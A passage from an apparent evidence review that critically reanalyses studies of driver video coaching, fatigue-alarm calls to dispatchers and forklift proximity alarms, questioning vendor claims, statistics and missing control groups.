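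That last interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a moderate harm, so the trial did not prove the lights useless. The lights also responded only to harsh manoeuvres, while much of what counted as serious risk was phone use or rolling through stop signs. A driver who texted while driving smoothly therefore saw a green light. Bell and colleagues suggested that lights might be more effective against harsh manoeuvres alone. NIOSH's summary for employers, *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, describes the result less carefully. It reports no decline in risky driving with in-vehicle feedback alone, although the share of serious clips fell from 10.5% to 7.5%, a decline not significantly larger than at the control sites.

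### How large the coaching effect was

The benefit of coaching may be smaller than the published ratios suggest. Bell and colleagues also reported the number of clips in each category, which allows a rough check. At the sites with coaching, the odds of a serious clip fell 46%, from 0.117 at baseline to 0.064 during coaching. At the control sites they fell 24%, from 0.144 to 0.109. Dividing the remaining 54% by the remaining 76% gives a ratio of 0.72, a much smaller benefit than the published 0.52.

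| Comparison | Published odds ratio | Odds ratio from the pooled counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lights plus coaching against control | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lights plus coaching against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Lights alone against control | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| After feedback ended, against control | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Some difference between the published ratios and those calculated from the counts is normal, because the statistical model allowed for repeated clips from the same vehicle and the published counts merge the baselines of the sites that had lights first and those that had coaching first. But every published ratio is close to the square of the ratio from the counts. A model would produce that pattern if it mistakenly added changes instead of averaging them. If that is the explanation, the significance tests still hold, but coaching cut the odds by about 28% relative to control, not 48%.

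The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The analysis treated vehicles at the same site as independent, but drivers at a site share a supervisor, and how good that supervisor is affects them all. The researchers had also assigned conditions by site, and there were only 20 sites.

By a generous measure, supervisors did much of the coaching they had agreed to do. Of the 292 drivers with at least one serious clip during the coaching period, 258 (88%) had at least one session on record. This measure counts a driver who had a serious clip every week as coached after a single session. At one site, supervisors reached only 52% of the drivers they should have seen. Nobody recorded what supervisors said in the coaching sessions.

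The vendor's role in the trial is another reason for caution. It supplied the equipment and trained the supervisors. It also coded the videos, because NIOSH kept its researchers from seeing the footage to protect drivers' privacy. The vendor did not score the severity of collisions because of concerns about liability, and Bell and colleagues left them out of the analysis, so recorded crashes did not count as risky driving.

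### When the threshold moves

Drivers soon learn to "drive softer", as the vendor put it, and set off the accelerometer less often. The vendor then normally adjusts the trigger threshold for all vehicles of a given type, to keep enough clips coming in for coaching.

It had a reasonable argument for doing so. In this example, drivers brake more gently over six months but use their phones as much as before.

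| | January | June, same threshold | June, more sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips per month | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Clips with a phone in the hand | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of clips with a phone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No single threshold gives a correct trend for both braking and phone use. With the same threshold, phone clips fall by 60% even though phone use has not changed, because the recorder has fewer chances to capture it. The more sensitive threshold corrects the phone count but makes it look as if braking has not improved, when it has.

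Bell and colleagues asked the vendor for a separate set of clips, recorded at thresholds that stayed fixed throughout the study and were more sensitive than the commercial ones. Hard braking in a medium-duty truck, for example, triggered a clip at 0.236 g. The system picked one of these clips at random per vehicle per day, and the researchers analysed the share that showed serious risk. The vendor's adjustable clips were used only for coaching. This removed the most obvious way for the vendor's settings to affect the result, but the share would not show an improvement if a driver halved both dangerous and harmless hard braking.

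An employer reading a vendor's dashboard faces the same problem but lacks the researchers' solution. A falling line could reflect safer driving, softer braking with the same phone habits, or a changed threshold. A flat line could hide a real improvement. Before using the trend to judge a coaching programme or pay a bonus, the employer should ask the vendor for the date of every threshold change. For braking, the useful figure is events per thousand miles at a fixed threshold. On a system with accelerometer triggers, the share of reviewed clips showing phone use or an unfastened seat belt is a better guide than the count.

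### Two carriers without a control group

Vendors and researchers often cite an earlier study, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety in the United States, paid for the study and published it. The vendor, DriveCam, was the only company to answer the researchers' call for proposals. It provided at least 100 recorders for free, found the two fleets and coded the clips.

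Each carrier chose 50 trucks. For four weeks, the recorders collected clips while the feedback light was off and managers could not see the footage. For the next 13 weeks, the light worked and managers were supposed to coach. Recorded events per 10,000 miles fell by 38% at Carrier A, a long-haul company, and by 52% at Carrier B, which made local deliveries. The trial had no control group. At the NIOSH trial's control sites, the odds of serious risk fell by 24% with neither lights nor coaching, so part of each decline might have happened anyway.

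The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Hickman and Hanowski reported p-values of 0.046 and 0.03 from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, although they had planned their sample size around a two-sided test. A two-sided test would give values of about 0.09 and 0.06, so neither fall would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Carrier B had the larger fall but did almost none of the coaching. Its drivers returned 14 coaching questionnaires and reported watching the video with a manager in only one. Most feedback came as messages to all drivers over the dispatching device, such as a reminder to obey the seat-belt policy. Many drivers distrusted the programme and covered the camera. The recorders logged two clips with a blocked driver camera during the baseline weeks and 276 afterwards.

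The report's own counts show how much that could matter. The rates below come from dividing them by the miles driven.

| Events per 10,000 miles | Carrier A, before | Carrier A, during | Carrier B, before | Carrier B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without a seat belt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| All other events | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Carrier B's decline came entirely from fewer clips of drivers without seat belts, and its other events became more frequent. The reminders may have persuaded drivers to buckle up, but covering the cameras would also have reduced the number of these clips, and the two explanations look the same in the data. Hickman and Hanowski acknowledged that the "high rate of sabotage" cast some doubt on Carrier B's result.

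At Carrier A, where managers did follow the coaching method, events fell by 42% among the 13 drivers who watched a video with a manager and by 34% among the 23 who did not. The researchers took this as support for video coaching, because the 42% fall was statistically significant and the 34% fall was not. The two falls are too similar, and the groups too small, to show that watching the video made a difference.

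Severe events fell by 75% among the drivers who watched a video, but managers had picked many of these drivers because of recent severe events. Drivers picked after a bad period tend to improve even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean. Hickman nevertheless told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the results "prove" that monitoring and coaching caused the reduction.

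### Hidden recorders in oilfield pickups

Drivers who know about a new camera may behave better from the first day, so the baseline can understate their usual risky driving. Another Virginia Tech team addressed this problem in a pilot study of pickups that carried crews to wells in Colorado and Utah, reported in *Evaluation of an In-vehicle Monitoring System Among an Oil and Gas Well* (Krum, Miller and Soccolich, 2020). According to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020), the vendor fitted the monitoring devices without the drivers' knowledge. After the baseline period, the workers learned of the devices and received weekly scores, emailed reports and coaching for six weeks.

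In a study of 21 trucks commissioned by the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, speeding events fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. Speeding ranged from 3.6 to 8.7 events an hour before the drivers knew they were being monitored, and from about 1.5 to 3.6 afterwards. The study had no control group.

Because the drivers learned about the devices, saw their scores and had coaching in the same period, the study cannot separate the effects. Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, told Claims Journal that monitoring needed "some sort of accountability" to change behaviour, and cited NIOSH's earlier findings. His study could not test his claim because it had no period in which drivers knew about the monitoring but had no coaching. In a later presentation, *Oil and Gas Industry Recommended Practices for Improving Safety* (2022), Miller acknowledged that the extent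 of coaching "remains unmeasured". The pandemic had paused Virginia Tech's work on how companies carry out monitoring and coaching, and large-scale data collection in small fleets was listed as a next step.

In the same study, the three site workers whom the researchers followed closely averaged 15.4 hours a day on duty and commuting. A supervisor can coach such workers to slow down, but neither coaching nor a driving score would remove the risk of fatigue, which comes from the schedule and the distance to the wells.

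### Later comparisons

*Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on the Speeding Violations* (2024) made a larger controlled comparison, using records from an American long-haul fleet that had introduced its programme in stages. After four weeks without feedback, one group of 100 drivers had a blinking light in the cab and coaching from safety managers, while another 100 had neither. The comparison covered the next 30 full weeks. Who received coaching depended on the company's rollout, so the groups were not random. The data also did not include how far drivers exceeded the speed limit.

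| Speeding events per 1,000 miles | Drivers | First 4 weeks | Later 30 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, with feedback | 7 | 8.48 | 1.58 | −81% |
| Higher-risk, without feedback | 11 | 3.07 | 1.77 | −42% |
| Lower-risk, with feedback | 93 | 0.36 | 0.15 | −58% |
| Lower-risk, without feedback | 89 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −13% |

When the rows are combined, the rate fell by about 73% with feedback and 29% without it. But seven drivers account for roughly 70% of the fall in the feedback group. They started with a rate almost three times that of the higher-risk drivers without feedback, so they had much more room to improve. The lower-risk rows are a fairer comparison because those drivers started at similar rates, and the group with feedback did better there too.

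The 11 higher-risk drivers who received neither the light nor coaching still improved by 42%. The researchers had sorted drivers by only four weeks of data, and some of the 11 had probably just had a bad month. An employer who coaches only the worst drivers and then measures their progress could mistake this kind of improvement for an effect of the coaching. Coaching the few drivers with the most events may still be a good use of a supervisor's time, but the employer needs to compare them with similar uncoached drivers to know how much it helped.

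The randomised trials that the 2024 paper reviews tested feedback and incentives, not coaching. In a trial with taxi drivers, information about their speeding had little effect unless it came with a reward or a punishment. In another randomised trial, drivers with feedback and incentives improved more than drivers without feedback. A study of bus drivers found that small, reliable rewards were more effective than large, infrequent ones.

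These results raise the question of how much of the effect in the coaching trials came from the supervisor's advice, and how much from reminding drivers that someone with power over their jobs had seen the clip. Bell and colleagues did not know what rewards or penalties the two companies attached to safe or unsafe driving. Their coaching sites also had fortnightly calls with the vendor, and no site had coaching without lights. The trial therefore supports the package as a whole, but it cannot show which part was responsible for the effect.

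### After the coaching stops

In the NIOSH trial, the improvement persisted after the feedback ended. During about three months without lights or coaching, the share of serious clips at the sites that had received feedback was 4.8%, lower than at any earlier stage. The published odds ratio against control was 0.27 (0.12 to 0.60), while the ratio calculated from the pooled counts was 0.51. This suggests that drivers were not simply behaving well until the weekly meetings ended, though three months is too short to show a permanent change of habit.

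During coaching, the share of clips showing an unfastened seat belt fell from 21% to 14% at the intervention sites but rose from 31% to 40% at the control sites. After feedback ended, the difference was no longer significant, and Bell and colleagues concluded that the intervention sites' greater improvement had not lasted. However, the share among coached drivers had hardly changed, at 15%. The gap narrowed mainly because the share at the control sites fell from 40% to 25%, and Bell and colleagues do not explain why.

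Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) describes a longer test, which Susan Soccolich of Virginia Tech presented at a fleet conference that year. The researchers followed 354 drivers in seven fleets through a one-month baseline, nine months of monitoring and coaching, and two months after the intervention ended. Coaching worked better when it came within a week of the event and less well when it was sporadic. In Hickman and Hanowski's earlier study, managers took an average of six days to coach drivers after an event at Carrier A and ten days at Carrier B.

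The article gives results for only two of the seven fleets. High-severity events fell by 64% in one fleet during the programme and by 73% after it ended. In the other, they fell by 37% and then by 69%. Both fleets improved most after the coaching stopped, which is odd. Drivers might have needed months to absorb the lessons, but a change of season or routes could have had the same effect. The trial had no control group to help distinguish these explanations, and its one-month baseline makes seasonal effects hard to rule out.

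Virginia Tech has also had a commercial connection to this field. FMCSA's *Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers* (2016) describes the aims of a government field test of monitoring and coaching that the university's institute carried out. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the system came from Transecurity, a company created in 2006 by a team led by the institute's director. This connection is a reason for a team without such a tie to replicate the institute's findings, though it does not make them wrong.

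### The missing evidence on crashes

None of these trials shows that coaching prevents crashes. Bell and colleagues excluded crashes from their analysis, and the speeding study did not analyse them either. Hickman and Hanowski's recorders captured three collisions in about 450,000 miles before the programme and four in about 1.8 million miles during it. The collision rate fell by two thirds, but if the programme had no effect, a fall at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

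Those seven collisions amount to about three per million miles. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 110 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, and the two carriers together drove only 2.2 million. Large vendors record far more driving than such a trial would need, but employers would have to agree to leave a random half of their sites without coaching and to share complete crash records.

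Smaller studies of crash outcomes have not solved this. Bell and colleagues describe a 2013 pilot by Lisk and colleagues with 37 short-haul vehicles. Crash costs were 86% lower in the three years after cameras and coaching were introduced than in the three years before. Lisk and colleagues had no control group and did not report whether the number of vehicles or miles had changed. One expensive crash in the earlier period could account for much of the fall.

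Virginia Tech released a calculator that helps trucking companies decide whether safety equipment is worth the money. According to Claims Journal, it uses an estimate that video monitoring prevents between 20% and 52.2% of large-truck crashes that involve driver error. Its developers consulted a panel of trucking experts and said the numbers came from real-world data. The upper figure is identical to the fall in recorded events at Carrier B, where all of those events were clips of unbelted drivers. If the upper figure came from there, the calculator treats a fall in these events as a fall in crashes, even though seat belts do little to prevent crashes.

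Fewer clips of risky driving should still mean somewhat fewer crashes, because texting at the wheel and running stop signs are dangerous. The size of the reduction depends on which events decline. NIOSH notes that evidence is limited on which features of monitoring systems reduce crashes, and it planned to study which recorded behaviours are most closely associated with them.

### Older triggers and current cameras

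Together, the trials provide moderate evidence that coaching works. In the NIOSH trial, the only one with control sites, partial randomisation and a fixed threshold, coaching reduced serious risky driving more than lights alone did. The speeding results in the 2024 comparison also favour coaching. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the evidence that coaching halves the number of events comes mainly from studies that could not separate its effect from that of other changes.

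Most of this evidence also predates current AI detection. The recorders in the NIOSH and two-carrier studies started a clip after a jolt, and a person then checked it for a phone or an unfastened belt. Current cameras can detect a phone in the driver's hand while the vehicle is moving smoothly, and the alert can specify the behaviour within seconds. Warnings without coaching might therefore work better than the lights did, since drivers no longer have to guess what triggered the warning. Softer braking also distorts the results less, because detection no longer depends on a jolt.

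Newer detection systems that flag more behaviour give supervisors more clips to review, and a single meeting about a false alarm could make a driver stop trusting the supervisor. Vendors can also change what counts as an event by updating the software, which affects trends in the same way as moving a threshold. A modern version of the NIOSH trial would randomly assign sites to AI alerts alone, coaching alone, both or neither, measure events with one fixed version of the detection software, and count crashes from insurance records. It would still provide little evidence about drivers who are falling asleep at the wheel, for whom a fatigue alarm that reaches a dispatcher matters more than coaching the following week.

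## Before-and-after studies of fatigue alarms passed to a dispatcher

A coaching session takes place days after an event, which is too late for a driver who is falling asleep now. Some haulage companies therefore also send fatigue alarms to a dispatcher, who can phone the driver within minutes and order a stop. Most claims that this works go back to a 2017 study by Michael Fitzharris and three colleagues of one Australian freight company, which used cameras from Seeing Machines. In a summary for customers, *The importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue*, Seeing Machines calls its Guardian system "proven" to reduce fatigue events by more than 90%. Recorded events did fall by about that much, but it is far less certain how much of the fall came from phoning the driver.

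### Three periods at one freight company

Fitzharris and colleagues analysed existing camera records from 2011 to 2015. The records covered 342 trucks, about 1.1 million hours and almost 80 million kilometres, on short, medium and long routes. In the first period, the system recorded fatigue events without alerting the driver or the company. In the second, the driver got a spoken warning or a tone, and the seat pulsed once a second for four seconds. In the third, the vendor's monitoring centre also alerted the company's dispatch centre, which could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

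Throughout, a trained reviewer at the vendor watched a three-second clip of each event and decided whether it showed fatigue. Only confirmed events counted in the results. Drivers also heard the alarm for events that the reviewer then rejected.

| | Silent | Alarm to driver | Alarm plus report to company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.87 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
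| Chance of an event in the first three hours | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Average length of an event | 2.51 s | 2.30 s | 2.35 s |
| Fall from the silent period, all trucks (model) | | 66% | 94% |
| Fall from the silent period, same 16 trucks (model) | | 69% | 97% |

The three-hour figures are higher than the shares of all trips, presumably because many trips ended sooner than that.

The percentages in the last two rows come from a statistical model that adjusts for hours driven and allows for repeated trips by the same truck. For the whole fleet, the 95% confidence intervals run from 60% to 72% for alarms alone and from 93% to 95% for alarms plus reports. Simply dividing the hourly rates gives falls of 68% and 98%.

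By the model's figures, 100 events in the silent period fell to 34 with alarms and to about six when the company was also told of them. The second step removed 28 of the original 100 events, or 83% of those that remained after the alarms. The 83% is the better measure of what changed when the reports began.

### Whether the phone calls caused the second fall

The reports to the company came last, and no group of trucks stayed on alarms alone for comparison. If drivers were still learning from the alarms, events would have kept falling even without the reports. The company also introduced new information on fatigue and health in 2011, around the start of the silent period, and later used the camera data to counsel drivers and rearrange crews and rosters. Fitzharris and colleagues accepted that other changes in how the company managed its drivers might have contributed to the results. The company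 already had satellite tracking, speed management and driver education, and they left open whether a company with a weaker safety culture would do as well.

The fleet also changed during the study. The silent period had 56 events per 1,000 hours and 1.47 per 1,000 kilometres, which implies an average speed of about 38 kilometres an hour, compared with about 73 across the whole study. The first trucks with cameras must have done much more low-speed work than the fleet as a whole. Fitzharris and colleagues attribute the differences in speed to the gradual rollout, which brought in more types of truck and route.

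Their check on the 16 trucks present in all three periods deals with part of this problem. The falls were slightly larger than in the whole fleet, so a change of trucks is unlikely to explain the result. (The printed confidence interval for the 97% fall has an upper limit ten times too high, apparently from a misplaced decimal point.) But the data did not identify drivers, and the same truck could have had different drivers or routes in each period.

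Those 16 trucks also seem to have supplied all the data for the silent period, so the baseline for a study of 342 trucks may depend on a few dozen people. One or two drivers with untreated sleep apnoea could account for many of the events, and the rate would drop if they left or got treatment. The silent months may also have been unusually bad. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer found in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2019) that some companies buy fatigue cameras after a near miss, and event rates recorded from such a time tend to fall anyway through regression to the mean.

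The share of trips with a fatigue event is more informative than the total number of events. A dispatcher phones only after an event, so the call can prevent later events but not the first. Yet the share of trips with any event fell about sevenfold between the second and third periods, from 1.3% to 0.18%. A call might prevent an event on the driver's next trip in the same shift, but this would explain the whole fall only if shifts with a fatigue event had averaged about seven affected trips when drivers had alarms alone, which is hard to believe.

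Most of the fall must therefore have come from something that lasted longer than a shift. The calls may still have caused it. Drivers may have slept more to avoid a call from the dispatcher at night, or managers may have used the reports to move people off bad rosters. But new routes, different drivers and the company's other fatigue measures would also have reduced first events.

Fitzharris and colleagues could not observe what the dispatchers did. The dispatch centre may have replaced half the drivers reported to it, or advised nearly all of them to have a coffee, so other companies cannot learn from the study which response to copy. A large company could test whether the calls matter by randomly choosing half its depots to use alarms alone for a year, while dispatchers also phone drivers at the other half. It would need to keep rosters and training the same in both groups and record what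 each dispatcher decided.

### The vendor's part in the measurement

The system meant to reduce fatigue events also counted them, and the vendor's staff decided which ones were real. In the third period, confirming an event triggered a call to the company, which might have made some reviewers stricter. Fitzharris and colleagues thought any bias was minimal because reviewers followed set rules under supervision, the company could watch all the footage, and a vendor that missed real fatigue would risk legal liability after a crash.

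Their argument is fairly convincing, because to produce the second fall, reviewers would have had to reject more than four in five of the clips they would previously have confirmed. Higginson and colleagues also heard that vendors tended to report doubtful cases rather than drop them. However, a software update could also have changed what the camera detected over five years. Some sunglasses block the camera's infrared light, and the system discards images in which it cannot track the eyelids, so it would not count a sleepy driver wearing them.

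The study did not measure crashes, near misses or drifting out of the lane. Fewer long eye closures should mean fewer crashes, but the results don't show how many fewer. The events that remained in the third period were about as long as those in the second.

Fitzharris and colleagues disclosed close ties to the vendor, Seeing Machines, which paid for the work under a contract with the Monash University Accident Research Centre. A Seeing Machines employee extracted the data. Michael Lenné, who conceived the study with Fitzharris, had joined the company in 2014 as its chief scientific officer for human factors. Fitzharris did all the statistical analysis. The vendor's customer summary includes the 66% and 94% figures but omits the funding, Lenné's job and the limitations the researchers listed.

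### South African trucks and later claims

The main supporting evidence comes from two of the same researchers. In *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, Lenné and Fitzharris (2016) followed 49 trucks at three long-haul companies in South Africa for five months. After a baseline period without alarms, both the driver and the employer began to receive them in real time. Fatigue events fell by 93%, from a baseline rate almost identical to the Australian one.

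This is useful confirmation in some ways. One unusual manager or a few sleepy drivers are less likely to explain results from three companies than from one, and fleets and rosters have less time to change in five months. But this study also had no control group, and the same vendor's reviewers confirmed the events. Because the alarms and the reports to employers started together, the study cannot show whether the reports had any effect beyond that of the alarms.

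Seeing Machines has since used both studies to argue for a change in the law. Its *Submission to the National Transport Commission (NTC) in response to the HVNL* (2020) was part of a review of the Heavy Vehicle National Law, which limits truck drivers' hours in most of Australia. The company argued that fleets with fatigue monitoring should have more freedom over schedules, and that some drivers may be fit to drive beyond 14 hours. It supported this with eye measurements from 415 shifts. Drivers who started between midnight and 4 a.m. were sleepiest in the first few hours and became more alert later, while those who started between 8 a.m. and noon became sleepier towards the end.

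This is a good reason to doubt that hours alone predict fatigue, but it does little to support longer hours, because all those drivers were working within the existing limits. Neither the Australian nor the South African study tested whether an alarm makes a longer shift safe. An employer who used the 94% figure to justify longer shifts could add more fatigue than the alarms remove.

Other operators' figures have the same weakness as the original studies. Seeing Machines' *Croydon Tramlink & Guardian* reports an 86% fall in fatigue events on a London tram network since 2017, without a comparison group. Castle and Lynam, of Transport for London and the research company TRL, described a better-designed trial on London's buses. It ran for six months, compared results before and after with a comparison group, and covered more than 450 buses from all eight of the city's operators. It combined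 the cameras with new procedures for managing fatigue, so it too tested several measures together. Transport for London has since decided to require fatigue monitoring in future buses, according to Future Transport News' *TfL's new Bus Safety Standards mandate ADAS and driver monitoring systems*. The systems will have to work from 5 kilometres an hour, compared with 20 under national rules.

### How far a truck travels before the phone rings

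Vendors say their monitoring centres intervene in real time. Seeing Machines promises to contact the company "within minutes" of verifying a fatigue event, which excludes the time needed to upload and review the clip. A truck at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres a second. The first two rows of this timeline use Guardian's 1.5-second threshold and the average length of an event in the silent period, and the later times are assumptions.

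| Time since the eyes closed | What has happened | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | The alarm sounds in the cab | 38 m |
| 2.5 seconds | The driver's eyes are open again | 63 m |
| 2 minutes | The reviewer confirms fatigue | 3 km |
| 4 minutes | The company's dispatcher answers the centre | 6 km |
| 6 minutes | The driver answers the dispatcher | 9 km |
| 20 minutes | The truck reaches a place to park | 30 km |

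The 2.5-second episode ends almost two minutes before the reviewer finishes with the clip. Only the driver or an automatic braking or steering system could have kept the truck from leaving the road in that time. The dispatcher can prevent only the next episode, and only if it comes late enough for the driver to have stopped. If the driver's eyes close again after ten minutes, the dispatcher has already called, but the driver is still on the highway looking for somewhere to stop.

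Cutting the review from two minutes to 30 seconds would save only a little over 2 kilometres out of 30, because most of the delay comes afterwards, while people answer phones and the driver finds a parking place. A company might gain more by planning where a truck can stop on each route. It could also ask the driver to call in, which NHVR describes as good practice after a fatigue alert. The driver can call without waiting for anyone to review the clip, and can start looking for a place to stop as soon as the alarm sounds.

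Clips can also queue at the centre. Reviewers at Optix, another vendor, check up to two million clips a month, according to *Driver fatigue*, an article in the South African trade publication FleetWatch. That is about 46 a minute, day and night. If each took 20 seconds, Optix would need at least 15 people reviewing at all times, and more in the early morning, when fatigue on South African roads is worst according to its own data. In areas without a mobile signal, a clip may not reach the centre until long after the event.

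### A sample procedure for the call

The regulator's guide has a standard operating procedure that companies can copy for every fatigue alert. It leaves a blank for the job title of the person responsible for each step, so a company has to decide who that is before the first alert arrives. With Guardian, the vendor's reviewer has already verified the event. NHVR then sets out these steps:

1. The monitoring centre notifies the person the company has named, who is usually a supervisor or dispatcher.
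2. That person phones the driver, explains that the system has detected fatigue and tells the driver to pull over as soon as it is safe.
3. During the call, the caller completes a fatigue assessment and listens to how the driver sounds and how quickly the driver responds. The caller tells the driver to take a break, decides what happens next and writes it all down.
4. If the caller allows the driver to continue, the caller checks on the driver at intervals that the company has set in advance.
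5. The caller completes an incident report.
6. When the driver returns to the depot, they watch the clip together and discuss the route, the roster, whether the alarm startled the driver and what the driver did next.
7. The company looks for causes, audits the driver's recent work and rest hours, tells senior management and corrects whatever contributed.

At the second step, the guide's flowchart of risk ratings and breaks allows a low-risk driver to carry on after a first alert, whereas the operating procedure requires every driver to stop. A company that copied both documents would have to decide which one to follow for the first call.

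The driver and the supervisor must both agree before the driver restarts. On one of the guide's forms, a driver at low risk is fit to continue only if neither person has concerns. A driver at moderate or high risk must be reassessed after the break.

The flowchart has no assessment at the end of a seven-hour stop, but the guide's pre-start form could serve as one. Drivers use the form to declare that they have slept at least five hours in the last 24 and 12 in the last 48. A driver who slept five hours during the stop would meet the first condition but could still fail the second if they had slept badly at home beforehand.

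The written record includes the place and time of the alert, the time of the call, the shift times, the last break, any medication, earlier alerts since the last long rest, the driver's answers, the risk rating and the action taken. Fitzharris and colleagues lacked this information. With a few thousand completed forms matched to camera data, a researcher could compare drivers who took a 15-minute break with drivers who took 30 minutes, and see how soon each group had another event. Drivers also rate their alertness a second time on the form, after watching the clip. If those ratings are usually much lower than those they gave on the phone, the company has a good reason to rely less on the phone answers.

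If the driver does not answer, the caller keeps trying by phone, text or any other method, and checks the telematics to see whether the vehicle is moving. This is the weakest part of the procedure. A text could make the driver of a moving truck look away from the road, so the caller should check the telematics first and text only if the vehicle is parked. The procedure also has no time limit and no next person to contact. A company would have to add both, for example by having the caller contact another of its drivers on the same road after five minutes, and then the police if the truck is still moving erratically.

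The call can also fail at the company's end if the manager is asleep when the centre rings. NHVR lists on-call time among the costs of the technology. Adding a second name to the centre's contact list would cost little.

### What companies did when the alarm went off

The regulator wrote its guide because companies had been making up their own procedures. In 2019, Higginson and colleagues reported interviews with 79 people, including drivers, supervisors and owners, at 12 freight and bus companies. Most of the companies used the Seeing Machines system. Some made drivers stop at the next safe place after the first alert, while others waited until the third. At most companies, a supervisor phoned after the first alert and the driver made the final decision about whether to continue. No company let a driver continue after a third alert without a chance to sleep, but the amount of sleep they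 considered enough ranged from a power nap to seven hours.

For the first two alerts, most companies relied on a break of 15 to 30 minutes. None could give the interviewers evidence for that length, which they had chosen because they believed such breaks had some standing in the law on driving hours. The 2024 guide uses the same periods of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and seven hours. Its examples come from companies that use the technology, and the regulator prepared it with the same three researchers, according to NHVR's *Big step forward in fatigue safety with release of practical FDDT guidance* (2024). The guide has made common practice easier to copy, but it does not show that a 15-minute break is long enough.

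Stopping for seven hours does have a practical advantage, because Australian law requires a continuous rest of that length within each 24 hours. Drivers told Casey, Miles-Johnson and Stevens (2025), in *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, that stopping early for a few hours' sleep can leave too little time for the full rest. A dispatcher who orders a three-hour nap might therefore help the driver stay awake but cause a breach of the rules later in the day. An order to stop for seven hours avoids this but makes the delivery much later.

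In large companies with staff on duty around the clock, a line manager answered the alarm. Smaller companies often used a security service, whose staff followed a script, and in the worst cases nobody responded until the next day. The companies said most fatigue alerts came in the first two or three hours of a drive, often after a start between 3 and 6 a.m., when a small company is least likely to have anyone in the office. Monitoring cost about $80 to $100 a month per vehicle in 2019, or up to $2,000 a month for 20 trucks, not including the wages of staff to answer alarms at night.

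The results from the freight company may not apply to small firms. The company had a central dispatch centre, and all 12 companies in the regulator's interviews had at least 20 vehicles. Seeing Machines noted in its submission that more than 97% of Australian trucking companies had fewer than 20 employees. Eight of the 44 drivers and managers interviewed by Casey and colleagues said that mainly larger companies had the staff to watch live data. A small firm that buys the same cameras may get results closer to those of the study's second period than its third.

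Higginson and colleagues thought that many informal conversations between supervisor and driver were well informed, while some formal, scored questionnaires led to worse decisions because they left out the driver's own view. But conversations can also mislead, because tired people are poor judges of how tired they are. Supervisors said the clip helped with this by giving them something more objective to point to, which made it easier to ask for a rest break on a busy night. Drivers also liked having a person check the clip before their manager heard about it.

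The 12 companies were enthusiastic volunteers chosen by the regulator, and only three had installed the technology widely. All 12 gave drivers an absolute right to stop. The researchers had expected some companies to push drivers to continue whenever the camera raised no alarm. They found no sign of this, but a company that did so would have been unlikely to volunteer.

Many drivers used the alarms to learn their own signs of fatigue, such as rubbing their eyes, scratching their head or jiggling a foot. Some saw an alert as a professional failure, because the camera had detected their fatigue before they did. A driver who has learned to stop at the first sign will have fewer first episodes, something a call made after an episode cannot bring about. If drivers at the freight company learned in the same way, some of the improvement that followed the calls was a delayed effect of the alarm in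 the cab.

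## Experiments with proximity alarms around forklifts and construction machines

If a picker steps behind a moving forklift, a dispatcher's phone call would come too late, and only the operator, the picker or an automatic brake can prevent a collision. Supervisors and safety managers influence the outcome beforehand by deciding where the warning zone ends and what the machine does when someone enters it.

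### How the equipment measures distance

Tag systems detect a device that workers wear on a belt or vest. In the simplest kind, a reader on the machine picks up the tag's radio signal and sounds an alarm. In 2009, NIST, the US standards agency, described an early forklift prototype that alerted the driver to any tagged worker within a set radius. Many mining systems instead use a magnetic field, which gets stronger as the worker approaches the machine. Tags can work around corners and in the dark, and they don't react to pallets.

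*The Future of Mine Safety*, a review by Imam, Baïna and colleagues (2023), notes that simple radio tags do not give a worker's precise location, and that every person and vehicle needs one. Steel can distort magnetic systems. At one American coal mine, steel mesh enlarged the warning zones, and a manager explained that the zones would grow and shrink in a mine where only some tunnels had mesh. Warehouse racking is also steel, so a buyer should test the warning zone in several aisles.

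Radar, which needs no tags, sends out radio waves and detects their reflections, but according to Imam and colleagues it raises false alarms and cannot tell a pedestrian from an object. Ultrasonic sensors work the same way with sound, whose speed changes with temperature and humidity. Lidar, which times pulses of infrared light, measures distances accurately up to about 50 metres. A camera with recognition software can pick out human figures, but it needs enough light and a clear view, so it cannot detect a worker behind the end of a rack.

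Whatever sensor it uses, a proximity alarm compares a distance or signal strength with a threshold. It cannot distinguish a worker who has strayed too close from one who is there to guide the machine. *Pedestrian Traffic*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, tells forklift drivers to use a spotter for blind spots. A spotter who wears a tag and stands inside the alarm zone will keep the alarm sounding throughout the job. On a building site, the people who set off the alarm most often may be those who are supposed to be near the machine.

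### A forklift passing a picking station

Suppose a forklift drives past a picking station 20 times an hour for an eight-hour shift. The nearest picker stands three metres from the middle of the truck's lane, and an alarm sounds whenever anyone is within five metres of the front of the truck. On each pass, the alarm starts when the front of the truck is four metres short of the picker and stops when it is four metres beyond. At 8 kilometres an hour, the alarm sounds for 3.6 seconds, half of that time after the front of the truck has passed the picker.

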